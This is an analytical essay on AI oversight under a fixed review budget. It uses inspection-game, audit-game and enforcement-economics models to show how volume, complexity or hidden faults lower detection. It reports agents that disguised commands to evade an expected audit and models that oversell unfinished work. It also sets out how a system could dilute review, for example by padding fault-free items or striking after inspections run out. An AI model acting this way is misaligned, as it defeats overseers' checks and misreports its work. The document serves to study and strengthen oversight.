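# Oversight with a fixed review budget when the overseen AI can make checking more expensive

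## What does it mean for an AI system to raise the cost of checking it?

Overseeing an AI system means checking what it produces and deciding whether to accept it. The overseer may be a person, a team or another program. The overseen system may be a chatbot still in training or an agent, which is a program built around a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through long tasks by itself. Overseers have limited time for checking. How long a piece of work takes to check depends on its size, how its parts fit together and how easily a reader can find its faults. Since the overseen system produces the work, its behaviour partly determines how long checking takes, whether or not anybody meant it to.

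Researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, meaning how to check work that is too long or too hard for people to check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot whose true objective takes a lot of effort to evaluate. It looked for better ways to use a "limited oversight budget", such as combining a few evaluations of the true objective with many evaluations of an easier proxy. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses a later definition from Bowman and colleagues that focuses on ability, namely how to supervise a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires. Bodkin and colleagues expect overseers to run out of time long before they become unable to understand the work.

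The problem comes up both in training and in use. In training, the overseer's verdicts are used to adjust the model, so the model learns from any mistakes in them. In use, the overseer decides whether to merge code or let a command run, and a mistaken verdict can let a fault through. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that even if a method could judge any single action, applying it to every action would take too many resources in training, and even more so in use. It proposes delegating most checking to an AI judge that needs fewer resources, accepting that the judge will be less accurate and usually weaker than the system it oversees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that letting an agent run without step-by-step approval shifts the work to setting permissions beforehand and to validating and repairing results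 afterwards.

### A problem of quantity

Buck Shlegeris (2024), an AI safety researcher, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that the more central case is an AI that takes too many actions for humans to investigate each one thoroughly, even though they could understand any one of them after a long enough investigation. The overseer then has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a fault must be to go undetected. Shlegeris thinks people usually imagine the wrong case, in which an AI's actions have subtle properties that no human could understand, though he grants that this may happen.

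The argument depends on Shlegeris's view that much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. It seems quite plausible that a dangerous action by such a model would survive the hour or so of review it actually gets, but implausible that it would survive if a whole AI project spent its entire budget checking it. In an example from the discussion under the post, a coding agent submits a change to a code base, and the reviewer must judge how good the change is and whether it plants a vulnerability. The reviewer needs some grasp of the surrounding code, the agent's tests and the purpose of the change, but doesn't need to know the best possible solution.

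If large models learn from fewer examples, developers could train them on a small number of verdicts and have reviewers spend many more hours on each action. The speed of review matters separately from the amount, because an agent sits idle while it waits for approval of a risky step, and late verdicts make training worse.

Two papers raise serious objections to treating the difficulty of checking as a matter of degree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates mistakes people make for lack of time or care from mistakes that persist even with "perfect information and extended time", and counts the second kind as a fundamental limit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that solutions to aligning very advanced AI may rest on arguments humans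 cannot follow. Shlegeris concedes that for a subtle enough action, "too expensive to check" and "impossible to check" are equivalent. Treating difficulty as a matter of degree seems right for most code and data analysis, where faults tend to surface if someone keeps looking. It is less convincing for a judgement such as whether a body of experiments shows that the next model is safe, because experts could spend months on it and all reach the same wrong answer.

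### What a budget can catch

Suppose the overseer has B hours of review time for a period. The system delivers N items, and each takes c hours to check to some stated standard. Checking everything would take Nc hours, so once Nc is at least B, the budget covers a share B/(Nc) of the items. Checks are fallible too. Let q be the chance that a check finds a fault that is there. If the overseer picks items at random, the chance of catching a given faulty item is

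p = qB/(Nc).

While Nc is below B, the overseer can check everything and p is simply q.

With a budget of 100 hours, 200 items, one hour per item and q = 0.8, reviewers can check half the items, and the detection probability is 40%. If the system delivers twice as many items, each item takes twice as long to check, and q falls to 0.4, the detection probability drops to 5%. The table also assumes that one item in ten is faulty.

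| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items delivered (N) | 200 | 400 |
| Hours per check (c) | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that a check finds the fault (q) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Items checked in 100 hours | 100 | 50 |
| Coverage | 50% | 12.5% |
| Detection probability (p) | 40% | 5% |
| Faulty items | 20 | 40 |
| Expected faults caught | 8 | 2 |
| Expected faults missed | 12 | 38 |

After the change, the overseer's records look better because they show two faults instead of eight, but the number of missed faults has more than tripled. In *Flow-by-Flow*, an analysis of review in places such as patent offices and courts, Naito (2026) makes the general point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Naito uses nearly the same arithmetic (volume times load per item, compared with capacity) and calls it an "uncalibrated hypothesis", which is fair because real reviewers don't pick items at random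 and real items differ.

Repeated faults give the overseer more chances to catch one, though this helps little where a single missed fault does the damage. If the detection probability is 40%, the overseer has a 92% chance of catching at least one of five independent faulty items. If it is 5%, there must be 45 faulty items for a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues run the same calculation for audits that test whether staff understand their own AI-assisted research. If 5% of contributions would fail such an audit, auditors must draw 45 at random for a 90% chance of finding a failure. If a quarter would fail, nine are enough.

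Hiring more reviewers also doesn't solve the problem for long if output compounds. In Naito's model, if total checking work grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years.

### Volume, complexity and obfuscation

Greater volume increases N, since a document of double length counts as two items. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if it cannot keep pace. The company cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer's workload depends on the number of lines. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not expand because a fleet of agents can produce more patches.

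Complexity raises c, the time needed to check each item. A reviewer can check a code change confined to one function in minutes, but has to work out how the modules interact when a change of the same length is spread over a dozen of them. Naito divides the time per item into working out what kind of statement a passage makes, judging it by the standard for that kind, and acting on the verdict. A more accurate system tends to reduce mainly the time spent judging.

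Obfuscation lowers q by arranging the work so that even a careful checker has trouble locating the fault. Doubling N, doubling c and halving q have the same effect in the formula, each taking the example from 40% to 20%. But the overseer can read N from the delivery log and c from the timesheets, while no record shows q, because a missed fault looks exactly like sound work. To measure q, the overseer has to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

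Reviewers can also reduce c by accepting a lower q. If they spread 100 hours over all 400 items in the second column, each item gets fifteen minutes. Coverage rises to 100%, but each check is less likely to find a fault. Fatigue has a similar effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a finite pool of attention in which sending more actions to a human can make the outcome less safe. An AI monitor that uses little reviewer time can make the same trade with better results. If it took six minutes of the budget per item and found half the faults, it would check the original 200 items in 20 hours, with a detection probability of 50%. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, aims to reduce c without reducing q.

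An overseer facing hidden faults may instead spend extra hours on review to bring q back up. If that works, obfuscation amounts to a higher c, and Shlegeris's account still applies. But if q stays low however long the reviewer looks, a larger budget doesn't help, and the overseer must use a different kind of check or refuse the work.

A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed 29.6% human review and the other needed 39.2%, about a third more.

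### Why the cost goes up

Sometimes an AI's work takes longer to check simply because the task is hard, which we can call honest difficulty. For example, Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable research agents to design more elaborate experiments, which take longer to evaluate even if they are flawless.

Training can also favour hard-to-check work even when nobody, including the model, is aiming for it. If a model has 100 bad habits that graders notice 90% of the time and another 100 that they notice 10% of the time, q is 50% across the whole set. If training then removes every habit that a grader notices, about 10 from the first group and 90 from the second survive, and q for the remaining habits is 18%. The model has fewer faults, but reviewers are much worse at finding those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues describe this effect as optimisation pressure, which concentrates mistakes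 where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes a related pattern, models overselling unfinished work, mainly to poor grading on hard-to-check tasks. Its author explicitly does not regard the pattern as intentional sabotage.

The remaining cause is deliberate strategy, in which the system somehow represents the checking process and selects outputs because they will get past it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test wrongly expected a benchmark's scorer to audit their transcripts. The agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. Hochberg adds that the incident does not establish that training had selected for concealment, so even here the causes are hard to separate.

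A remedy that suits one cause can do harm when the cause is different. Penalising long or intricate answers might discourage padding, but if the work is hard to check because the task is difficult, it penalises good work, and the overseer would do better to look for quicker checks or more review hours. If the grading is at fault, it has to change, but penalising detected cheating can backfire. In Hochberg's mathematical model, such a penalty leaves the reward for undetected cheating in place. On tasks the system is not confident of solving, it therefore switches from open to concealed cheating whenever hiding reduces its net reward by less than the penalty would and cheating still earns more than honest work. Removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw in a test that made cheating possible, does not have this effect in the model. Rewarding honest reports that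 a task cannot be solved can also avoid it.

A strategic system can also respond to the checking rule itself and change whichever of N, c and q is easiest to change, so values of q measured on cooperative work may be a poor guide to q when the system is strategic. A review log looks much the same under all three causes. Hochberg proposes a test that compares the monitor used in training with one that played no part in it. If the independent monitor is suitably calibrated and finds cheating that the training monitor misses, the system is more likely to be hiding its cheating than to have stopped.

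### When cheating pays

Where there is something to deter, a simple condition says how much detection is enough. It comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a calculation of expected gain and loss; Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, carry it over to AI. Let g be the gain from getting faulty work accepted and F the penalty on detection. Cheating does not pay if

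pF > g.

The penalty has to exceed 2.5 times the gain when the detection probability is 40%, and 20 times the gain when it is 5%. The left-hand side is qBF/(Nc), so a system that changed N, c and q as in the example would cancel an eightfold increase in the penalty.

Versions of the condition include different losses. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation complies only if compliance costs less than the detection probability times the sum of the penalty and a further loss. If detection also takes away the gain, the required penalty falls to 1.5 times the gain at a 40% detection probability and 19 times at 5%.

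For a model in training, gain and penalty are amounts of reward. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately define "incentive" narrowly, so that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. In their basic analysis, training discourages misbehaviour only if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the gap in reward between aligned work and work that fails the audit, exceeds the extra reward from misbehaving. This assumes that audits always reach the right verdict (q = 1). After deployment, the penalty is harder to specify. An overseer can reject the work, restrict the system or retrain it, but how much any of these offsets the gain g depends on what training has made the system pursue.

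The condition also assumes that raising the cost of checking takes no resources from the AI system. That is nearly true when the system raises it by producing more output, which takes little beyond computing time. Hiding a fault well may take many more resources, and the calculation should then include them alongside the penalty.

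## How much can a limited number of inspections deter?

Arms-control planners worked on this question in the 1960s. A treaty might allow only a few inspections, and a country that wanted to break it could watch the inspectors come and go. The resulting models, known as inspection games, later spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in *Inspection games*. Each game has an inspector, who cannot check everything, and an inspectee, who would gain by breaking a rule. In AI oversight, these are the overseer and the overseen system.

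*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody plans around the inspector. Inspection games are therefore a better model of an AI that deliberately makes its work harder to check than of one whose work is inherently hard to check.

### Why neither side can be predictable

In the simplest game, the inspectee either violates or complies and the inspector either checks or doesn't, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, use these payoffs, with the inspectee's first in each cell:

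| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Inspectee complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always checked, the inspectee would comply, and the inspector would spend resources on checks that find nothing. If the inspector then stopped checking, the inspectee would start violating, and checking would be worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

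Suppose the inspector checks with probability x. Violating then earns the inspectee −x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 3x on average, while complying earns 0. These are equal at x = 2/3. If the inspectee violates with probability y, checking earns the inspector y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 on average, while not checking earns −2y. These are equal at y = 1/4. In equilibrium, the inspector checks two-thirds of the time and the inspectee violates a quarter of the time.

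Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so up to a point, more expensive checks raise the violation rate but leave the inspection rate unchanged. A check in the table costs the inspector 1. If it cost 2, the violation rate would double to 1/2, but the inspection rate would stay at 2/3. The general formula in Kolokoltsov and colleagues has the same property, with a violation rate proportional to the cost of a check. The inspectee's average payoff stays at 0, so it gains nothing from the higher cost. Once a check costs more than 4, however, the inspector does better never to check, and the inspectee can violate every time and gain 2. With a fixed review budget, the damage starts at a lower cost per check, because the budget covers fewer checks as they get more expensive.

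Inspection rates can affect behaviour even if the inspectee doesn't calculate its best strategy. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also analyse a large population whose members copy whatever strategy seems to be doing better for others. When the inspection rate is too low to deter a calculating inspectee, violating does better in this population too, so it spreads. Training a model by reward is arguably closer to this copying process than to a game between two calculating players.

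### Spreading inspections over time

In a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum, Melvin Dresher modeled an inspector who has m inspections to use over n periods. The inspectee may violate at most once, and sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it. The inspectee loses 1 if caught, gains 1 if it violates undetected and gets 0 if it never violates. The inspector's payoffs are the opposite.

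Take two periods and one inspection. If the inspector uses up the inspection in the first period and the inspectee has waited, the inspectee can violate safely in the second and gain 1. If the inspector saves the inspection, it will certainly check the second period, so an inspectee that has waited does best to comply and get 0. In the first period, then, the inspectee's expected gain is:

| | Inspect now | Save the inspection |
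|---|---|---|
| Violate now | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |

If the inspector inspects now with probability x, the inspectee's expected gain is 1 − 2x from violating now and x from waiting. These are equal at x = 1/3, so the inspector saves the inspection for the last period with probability 2/3. The same calculation for the inspector gives a 1/3 probability that the inspectee violates now. One inspection for two periods cuts the inspectee's expected gain from 1 to 1/3.

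Longer games repeat this step. Let V(n, m) be the inspectee's expected gain with n periods and m inspections left. The bottom row of the table becomes V(n − 1, m − 1) and V(n − 1, m), with V(n, 0) = 1 because an uninspected violation is safe, and V(n, n) = 0 because the inspector can check every period. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version of this recursion. For Dresher's payoffs the solution is

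V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, and S(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). The inspector inspects in the current period with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m). For n = 2 and m = 1 both expressions give 1/3.

Avenhaus and Krieger also solve a version in which both sides fix their plans at the start and the inspectee cannot see the inspections. If checks never err, the inspectee complies when its gain is less than m/n times the sum of the gain and the penalty. The table compares the two versions over ten periods.

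| Inspections in ten periods | Expected gain if the inspectee sees them | Expected gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0 |

Five inspections are enough to remove the gain from a violation if the inspectee cannot see them, but an inspectee that can see them can wait until the inspector has none left. Avenhaus and Krieger find that when inspections are observed, the inspector cannot deter violations completely unless it can inspect every period. This gives the overseer of an AI a reason to hide how much of the review budget is left, which may be difficult if the AI can tell from reviewers' comments which of its changes somebody has read.

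Checks that miss faults weaken deterrence further. If a check finds a fault only with probability q, the probability of detection falls from m/n to qm/n, and the condition for compliance in the unseen game uses this lower value.

In von Stengel's solution, the probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, not on how many violations the inspectee intends or what each is worth. The solution therefore suits an overseer who doesn't know which violations have already gone undetected. Von Stengel proves that this independence holds only when the penalty is proportional to the reward for each violation. If being caught ends the game with no further penalty, the solution is random sampling, with every set of m periods equally likely. A penalty shifts inspections towards the end.

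### Announcing a random plan

In the games so far, the inspector randomises privately. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) let the inspector announce its inspection probabilities in advance. The inspectee cannot announce its own strategy in reply, because it has promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break that promise. Maschler's inspector also counts a caught violation as a loss, because inspection failed to prevent it, but as a smaller loss than a missed violation.

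Suppose that in the two-period game the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a caught one. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects the first period with probability 1/3, the inspectee violates there with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits to the same 1/3, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and waiting, so any slight increase above 1/3 makes waiting strictly better. The inspectee therefore violates only if the inspection has already been used. The inspector's expected loss falls to 1/3, while the inspectee's expected gain is 1/3 in both cases. Von Stengel shows that, for any number of periods and inspections, the inspector commits to the probabilities it would have used anyway, and violations happen only after the inspections run out.

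The commitment has to be credible, because once the inspectee complies, the inspector would rather save the effort of checking. A company under deadline would likewise rather skip a scheduled review. To make the commitment credible, von Stengel's version uses a roulette wheel or another device whose probabilities outsiders can verify.

Commitment also helps only if the inspector wants compliance. In the first game of this section, the inspector earns 1 for catching a violator. If it could announce an inspection rate, it would choose one just under 2/3. The inspectee would then always violate, and the inspector would earn close to 0 on average, compared with −2/3 if it deterred violations outright. A review team whose managers judge it by the number of faults it catches has a similar incentive not to deter every fault.

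### When complying has a price

In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a game in which a player can pay to avoid violating. Their example is a firm with truckloads of toxic waste. Dumping a load in the river is free unless an inspector is watching, in which case it costs 1. Legal disposal costs h, which is between 0 and 1. The survey in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' paper describes the payment differently, saying that in variants by Maschler and by Ferguson and Melolidakis, a violator can pay to escape capture.

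Suppose a firm has one load to dispose of within two days, and the inspector has one inspection. Being caught dumping costs the firm 1, and legal disposal costs h. If the inspector watches the first day with probability x, dumping that day costs the firm x on average. Waiting costs (1 − x)h on average, because the firm can dump freely on the second day if the inspection has been used and must otherwise pay for legal disposal. The inspector makes these costs equal by choosing x = h/(1 + h). When legal disposal costs as much as being caught, the inspector must watch the first day half the time. This falls to a third of the time at h = 0.5, which is Dresher's game on a different scale, and to only 9% at h = 0.1. Making honest work easier can therefore substitute for inspections. Hochberg's suggestion of rewarding a model for admitting that it cannot solve a task would have a similar effect.

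Repeated violations are much harder to deter if each catch penalizes only the violation caught. Suppose the firm has 20 loads, 20 days and a legal disposal cost of 0.5 per load, and the inspector can watch on one day. Disposing of everything legally would cost 10, whereas dumping everything would cost at most 1, because the inspector can catch only one load. In von Stengel's model, by contrast, the first catch ends the game, so the inspectee loses all later opportunities. An overseer that fixes the one fault it finds and accepts the rest of the batch is in the same position as the waste inspector.

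### How many items to sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, must choose how many items to check from a larger stock. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency aims for a given probability of finding at least one defective item if enough are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of material.

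Suppose r of N items are faulty and the inspector checks n at random. The chance of missing any given faulty item is 1 − n/N. Treating the faulty items as independent, the chance of missing them all is (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing every one, gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/r)).

For 300 items and b = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Faulty items (r) | Items to check (n) |
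|---|---|
| 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 5 | 136 |
| 2 | 233 |
| 1 | 285 |

The approximation is good here. An exact calculation for ten faulty items gives 77 checks instead of 78.

If a violator needs only one fault, sampling saves almost no work, because the chance of detection equals the share of items checked. An overseer who checks 78 of 300 code changes because they expect about ten bad ones has a 26% chance of catching a single planted vulnerability. If each check finds a fault only 80% of the time, even checking all 300 leaves a 20% chance of missing it, so no sample size can reduce that chance to the 5% target.

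Nuclear inspectors have some protection against this, because each item holds a limited amount of material and a diverter may need to tamper with several. The protection depends on the items being similar. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, note that the formula assumes items of equal weight, although weights generally vary to some extent. A later paper, *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, models a diverter who empties as few items as possible. If some items are heavier than average, the diverter may need fewer of them, and the inspector needs a larger sample. AI-written code has no comparable minimum number of changes, since one changed line can be enough.

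### Items that take different times to check

Audit games extend the inspection game to many possible targets. (Trial audits of AI models are also called "auditing games", but those are experiments.) *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that looks for employees who open patients' records improperly. The auditor announces a probability of auditing each target and a level of punishment, and the attacker then picks the target that suits it best. In the best policy, a target the attacker doesn't pick gets no audits if it is already unattractive enough, and otherwise gets just enough to make it no more attractive than the one the attacker picks.

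The basic model has a single audit to allocate, and every target costs the same to audit. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) adds several auditors, each of whom can audit one target and may be limited to certain kinds. If only two reviewers can read cryptographic code and there are 20 such items, at most 10% of those items can be audited, however many other reviewers are free.

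Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, add a fixed budget and let each type of alert use a different amount of it to check. They studied Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where about 1.8 million accesses to patient records on a workday set off more than 30,000 alerts. Their auditor chooses a random order for checking the types and limits how much of the budget goes to each. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, so they use approximations.

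Suppose an overseer has 50 hours to check 100 one-hour items and 10 ten-hour items. The violator gains the same from a fault in any item, the penalty is the same, and every check finds the fault. The violator would use whichever kind of item is checked at a lower rate, so the overseer should check both kinds at the same rate. Checking everything would take 200 hours, so the detection probability is 50/200, or 25%. If the ten-hour items became twenty-hour items, checking everything would take 300 hours and the detection probability would fall to about 17%.

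| | Ten-hour items | Twenty-hour items |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to check everything | 200 | 300 |
| Detection probability for every item | 25% | 16.7% |
| One-hour items checked, on average | 25 | 16.7 |
| Long items checked, on average | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Hours spent on long items | 25 | 33.3 |

Under the simple condition pF > g, the penalty needed to deter a violation rises from four times the gain to six times. The overseer cannot avoid this by changing the allocation. If it kept coverage of the one-hour items at 25%, coverage of the long ones would drop to 12.5%, and the violator would target those instead. The detection probability has also fallen for the one-hour items, even though they haven't changed. A system could therefore protect a fault in a short item by padding long items that contain no faults.

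Equal detection rates are best only when the stakes are equal. Suppose that in the original case a fault is worth 2 in a ten-hour item and 1 in a one-hour item, and that a violator who is caught keeps the gain but receives a penalty of 4. The overseer should then inspect 37.5% of the ten-hour items and 12.5% of the one-hour items, which uses the full 50 hours and leaves the violator an expected net gain of 0.5 from a fault in either kind of item.

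### When the inspectee sets the costs

These calculations treat the time each check takes as given. Yan and colleagues assume that the auditor knows how much of the budget each type of alert will use before choosing a policy. An overseer also needs to know this to commit to a coverage rate. If it promises to check 25% of items, expecting each check to take ten hours, and each takes twenty, the promised checks need 75 hours and the budget is 50. The overseer must either break the promise or run out of budget partway through, and in Dresher's game a violator waits for the inspections to run out.

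Yan and colleagues also assume that the auditor can learn the normal flow of alerts from past logs. They argue that attackers would almost never manipulate this flow, because doing so would cost far more than a few undetected attacks could earn. That is plausible in a hospital, where one dishonest employee accounts for a tiny share of the record accesses, but much less so when a single AI system produces the whole workload, including any faulty work.

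The list of targets may not be fixed either. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), a later paper on database audits, criticises the models by Blocki and colleagues for treating alerts as a set of existing targets. An AI system can create new targets. In the example, adding 100 honest one-hour items has the same effect as doubling the length of the ten long ones, since either brings the total to 300 hours.

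In an audit game, the auditor commits to a rule first and the attacker then chooses where to strike. If the attacker can also choose how long its work takes to check, it will do so knowing the auditor's rule. When the stakes are equal, the best policy for any given set of checking times is to make detection equally likely on every item, but under that policy every added hour of checking lowers the chance of detection on all of them. If checking everything would take 1,000 hours, the 50-hour budget gives a detection probability of 5%. Unless adding work disadvantages the system or the overseer's rule penalises it, the system has no reason to stop at 1,000 hours.

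## What do penalties achieve when violators can pay to hide?

An overseer whose budget gives it only a 5% chance of detecting a violation might try to compensate with a larger penalty. There is a well-known argument in the economics of law enforcement that this should work. It grew out of the 1968 essay behind the condition pF > g, reprinted as Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Becker asks how much a society should spend on catching offenders, and how severely it should punish them, to minimize its total losses from crime.

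Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, illustrate the argument with numbers. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection gives an expected fine of $1,000. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance gives the same expected fine, so it equally deters an offender who cares only about the average, and the state needs far fewer inspectors. The state can keep raising the fine and reducing detection until the fine takes everything the offender owns. The argument is weaker if offenders dislike risk, because rare, very large fines then do extra harm to those who still offend. Becker also mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction influences offenders more than the punishment does.

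In this argument the enforcer alone sets the chance of detection. An offender who can lower that chance has more reason to do so as the fine grows.

### Buying a lower chance of capture

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend resources to lower their chance of being caught and fined. He finds that the highest possible fine is then not necessarily the best. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, but resources spent on hiding are lost to everybody.

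Suppose the detection probability is 20% for a violator that makes no effort to hide, and 0.2e^(−a) for one that spends an amount a on hiding. With a fine of F, the violator's total burden is

a + 0.2F·e^(−a).

The violator stops spending on hiding when one more unit would reduce the expected fine by only one unit. If the fine F is above 5, that happens at a = ln(0.2F). The detection probability is then 1/F, so the expected fine is always 1 and the total burden is 1 + ln(0.2F).

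| Fine | Burden without hiding | Spent on hiding | Detection probability | Burden with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 0.1% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 0.01% | 8.6 |

Each tenfold increase in the fine adds only 2.3 to the burden. To deter a violation worth 10, the enforcer would need a fine of about 40,500, whereas a fine of 50 would be enough if violators couldn't hide.

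Higher fines still deter some people in this example, but they make everyone else harder to catch. Suppose there are 100 potential violators, of whom ten would gain 5 each and ninety would gain 10 each. With a fine of 100, all of them violate, they spend a total of 300 on hiding, and the enforcer catches an average of one per round. With a fine of 1,000, the ten give up, the other ninety spend a total of 477 on hiding, and the enforcer catches about one every eleven rounds. Recorded violations fall by 91%, while actual violations fall by 10%.

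Becker's argument can be defended against this particular example. The violator's choice depends only on the fine multiplied by the 20% starting rate, so an enforcer who raises the fine from 100 to 1,000 could also cut the starting rate to 2%. Spending on hiding would stay at 3.0 and the burden at 4.0, and the enforcer would save money on inspections. The case against very high fines is therefore stronger where hiding responds more to the size of the fine than to the frequency of checks.

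Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, studies the case where hiding and policing are strategic complements (roughly, more of either makes the other more worthwhile). He shows that if hiding responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity, the maximal fine is always efficient. However, harsher policies lead to fewer arrests, and crime may rise at the same time.

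An overseer with a fixed review budget gains little from the saving in inspections. It wants as much detection as the budget allows, so the relevant comparison is the one in the table, where the starting rate stays at 20%.

### How harsher enforcement can increase violations

In *Deterrence and avoidance*, Nussim and Tabbach (2009) show that raising punishment or enforcement effort can increase crime when offenders can hide. This could happen, for example, if a single expense conceals many violations.

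Suppose a violator has five jobs that it could do dishonestly, for gains of 10, 7, 6, 3 and 1. The enforcer detects 20% of open violations. The violator can spend 20 once to reduce the detection rate to 1% for all five jobs.

| | Fine of 20 | Fine of 40 | Fine of 40, and 3 extra for each honest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result without hiding | 11, from three violations | 2, from one violation | 0, from none |
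| Best result with hiding | 6, from five violations | 5, from five violations | −7.2, from three violations |
| What the violator does | Three open violations | Five hidden violations | Honest work only |

Hiding isn't worth the expense when the fine is 20, but it is when the fine doubles to 40. Once the violator has paid to hide, even the least profitable violations are worth committing. The number of violations rises from three to five, while the detection probability drops from 20% to 1%. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) describe a similar effect on the seriousness of offences, which they apply to price-fixing cartels. Tougher penalties encourage offenders to put more resources into avoiding detection, and the lower risk can lead them to commit a worse offence.

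The last column shows the alternative that Nussim and Tabbach favour, which is to make honest work pay better. This reduces both crime and hiding. In the example, an extra 3 for each honest job costs the enforcer 15 in total and removes every violation. Cheaper legal disposal had much the same effect in Ferguson and Melolidakis's waste-dumping game, where nobody could hide.

### Punishing or taxing concealment

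Enforcers can also penalise the hiding itself. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the US Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice in 2002, and in January 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantially obstructive acts. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that such penalties encourage offenders to do less to avoid detection, but also to conceal more carefully whatever avoidance they still attempt.

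In the running example, an extra penalty for hiding can lead a violator to spend more on hiding. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100, the extra penalty is 900, and the enforcer discovers the hiding only when it discovers the violation. A violator that doesn't hide faces an expected fine of 20. One that hides faces a total of 1,000 if caught, but its burden is only 6.3. It therefore still hides, and spends 5.3 on hiding instead of the 3.0 it would spend without the extra penalty. Adding another penalty for concealing the hiding would have the same problem.

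Sanchirico would rather change how investigators collect evidence, so that hiding takes more effort or achieves less. He recommends methods that exploit people's limited reasoning and the difficulty of holding a conspiracy together. Questioning conspirators separately is a familiar method that exploits both.

Unlike a punishment, a tax on the means of hiding applies whether or not anyone catches the violator. Tabbach and Nussim (2011), in *Controlling Avoidance*, find that such a tax, where feasible, reduces hiding and consequently crime, while punishing concealment afterwards may increase both. In the running example, a tax that doubles the price of hiding deters slightly more than a tenfold increase in the fine, and it raises the probability of detection, which the larger fine lowers.

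| Policy | Amount of hiding, before tax | Detection probability | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 100 | 3.0 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Fine of 1,000 | 5.3 | 0.1% | 6.3 |
| Fine of 100, with the price of hiding doubled | 2.3 | 2% | 6.6 |

Tabbach and Nussim suggest that holding lawyers and accountants liable for helping offenders hide could act as a tax of this kind, presumably because these professionals would raise their fees to cover the risk. But it is hard to identify the means of hiding beforehand. A charge per line of code, for example, would apply to long but honest code as well as to padding.

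### Self-reports and self-adjusting penalties

Some enforcers offer a lower penalty to violators who come forward. Robert Innes's 2001 paper *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* analyses this policy for violators who can hide. In the running example, a violator facing a fine of 100 bears a burden of 4.0 if it hides. If the enforcer charges 3.9 to anyone who reports a violation, the violator is better off reporting. Deterrence barely changes, but nobody spends anything on hiding and the enforcer learns about every violation.

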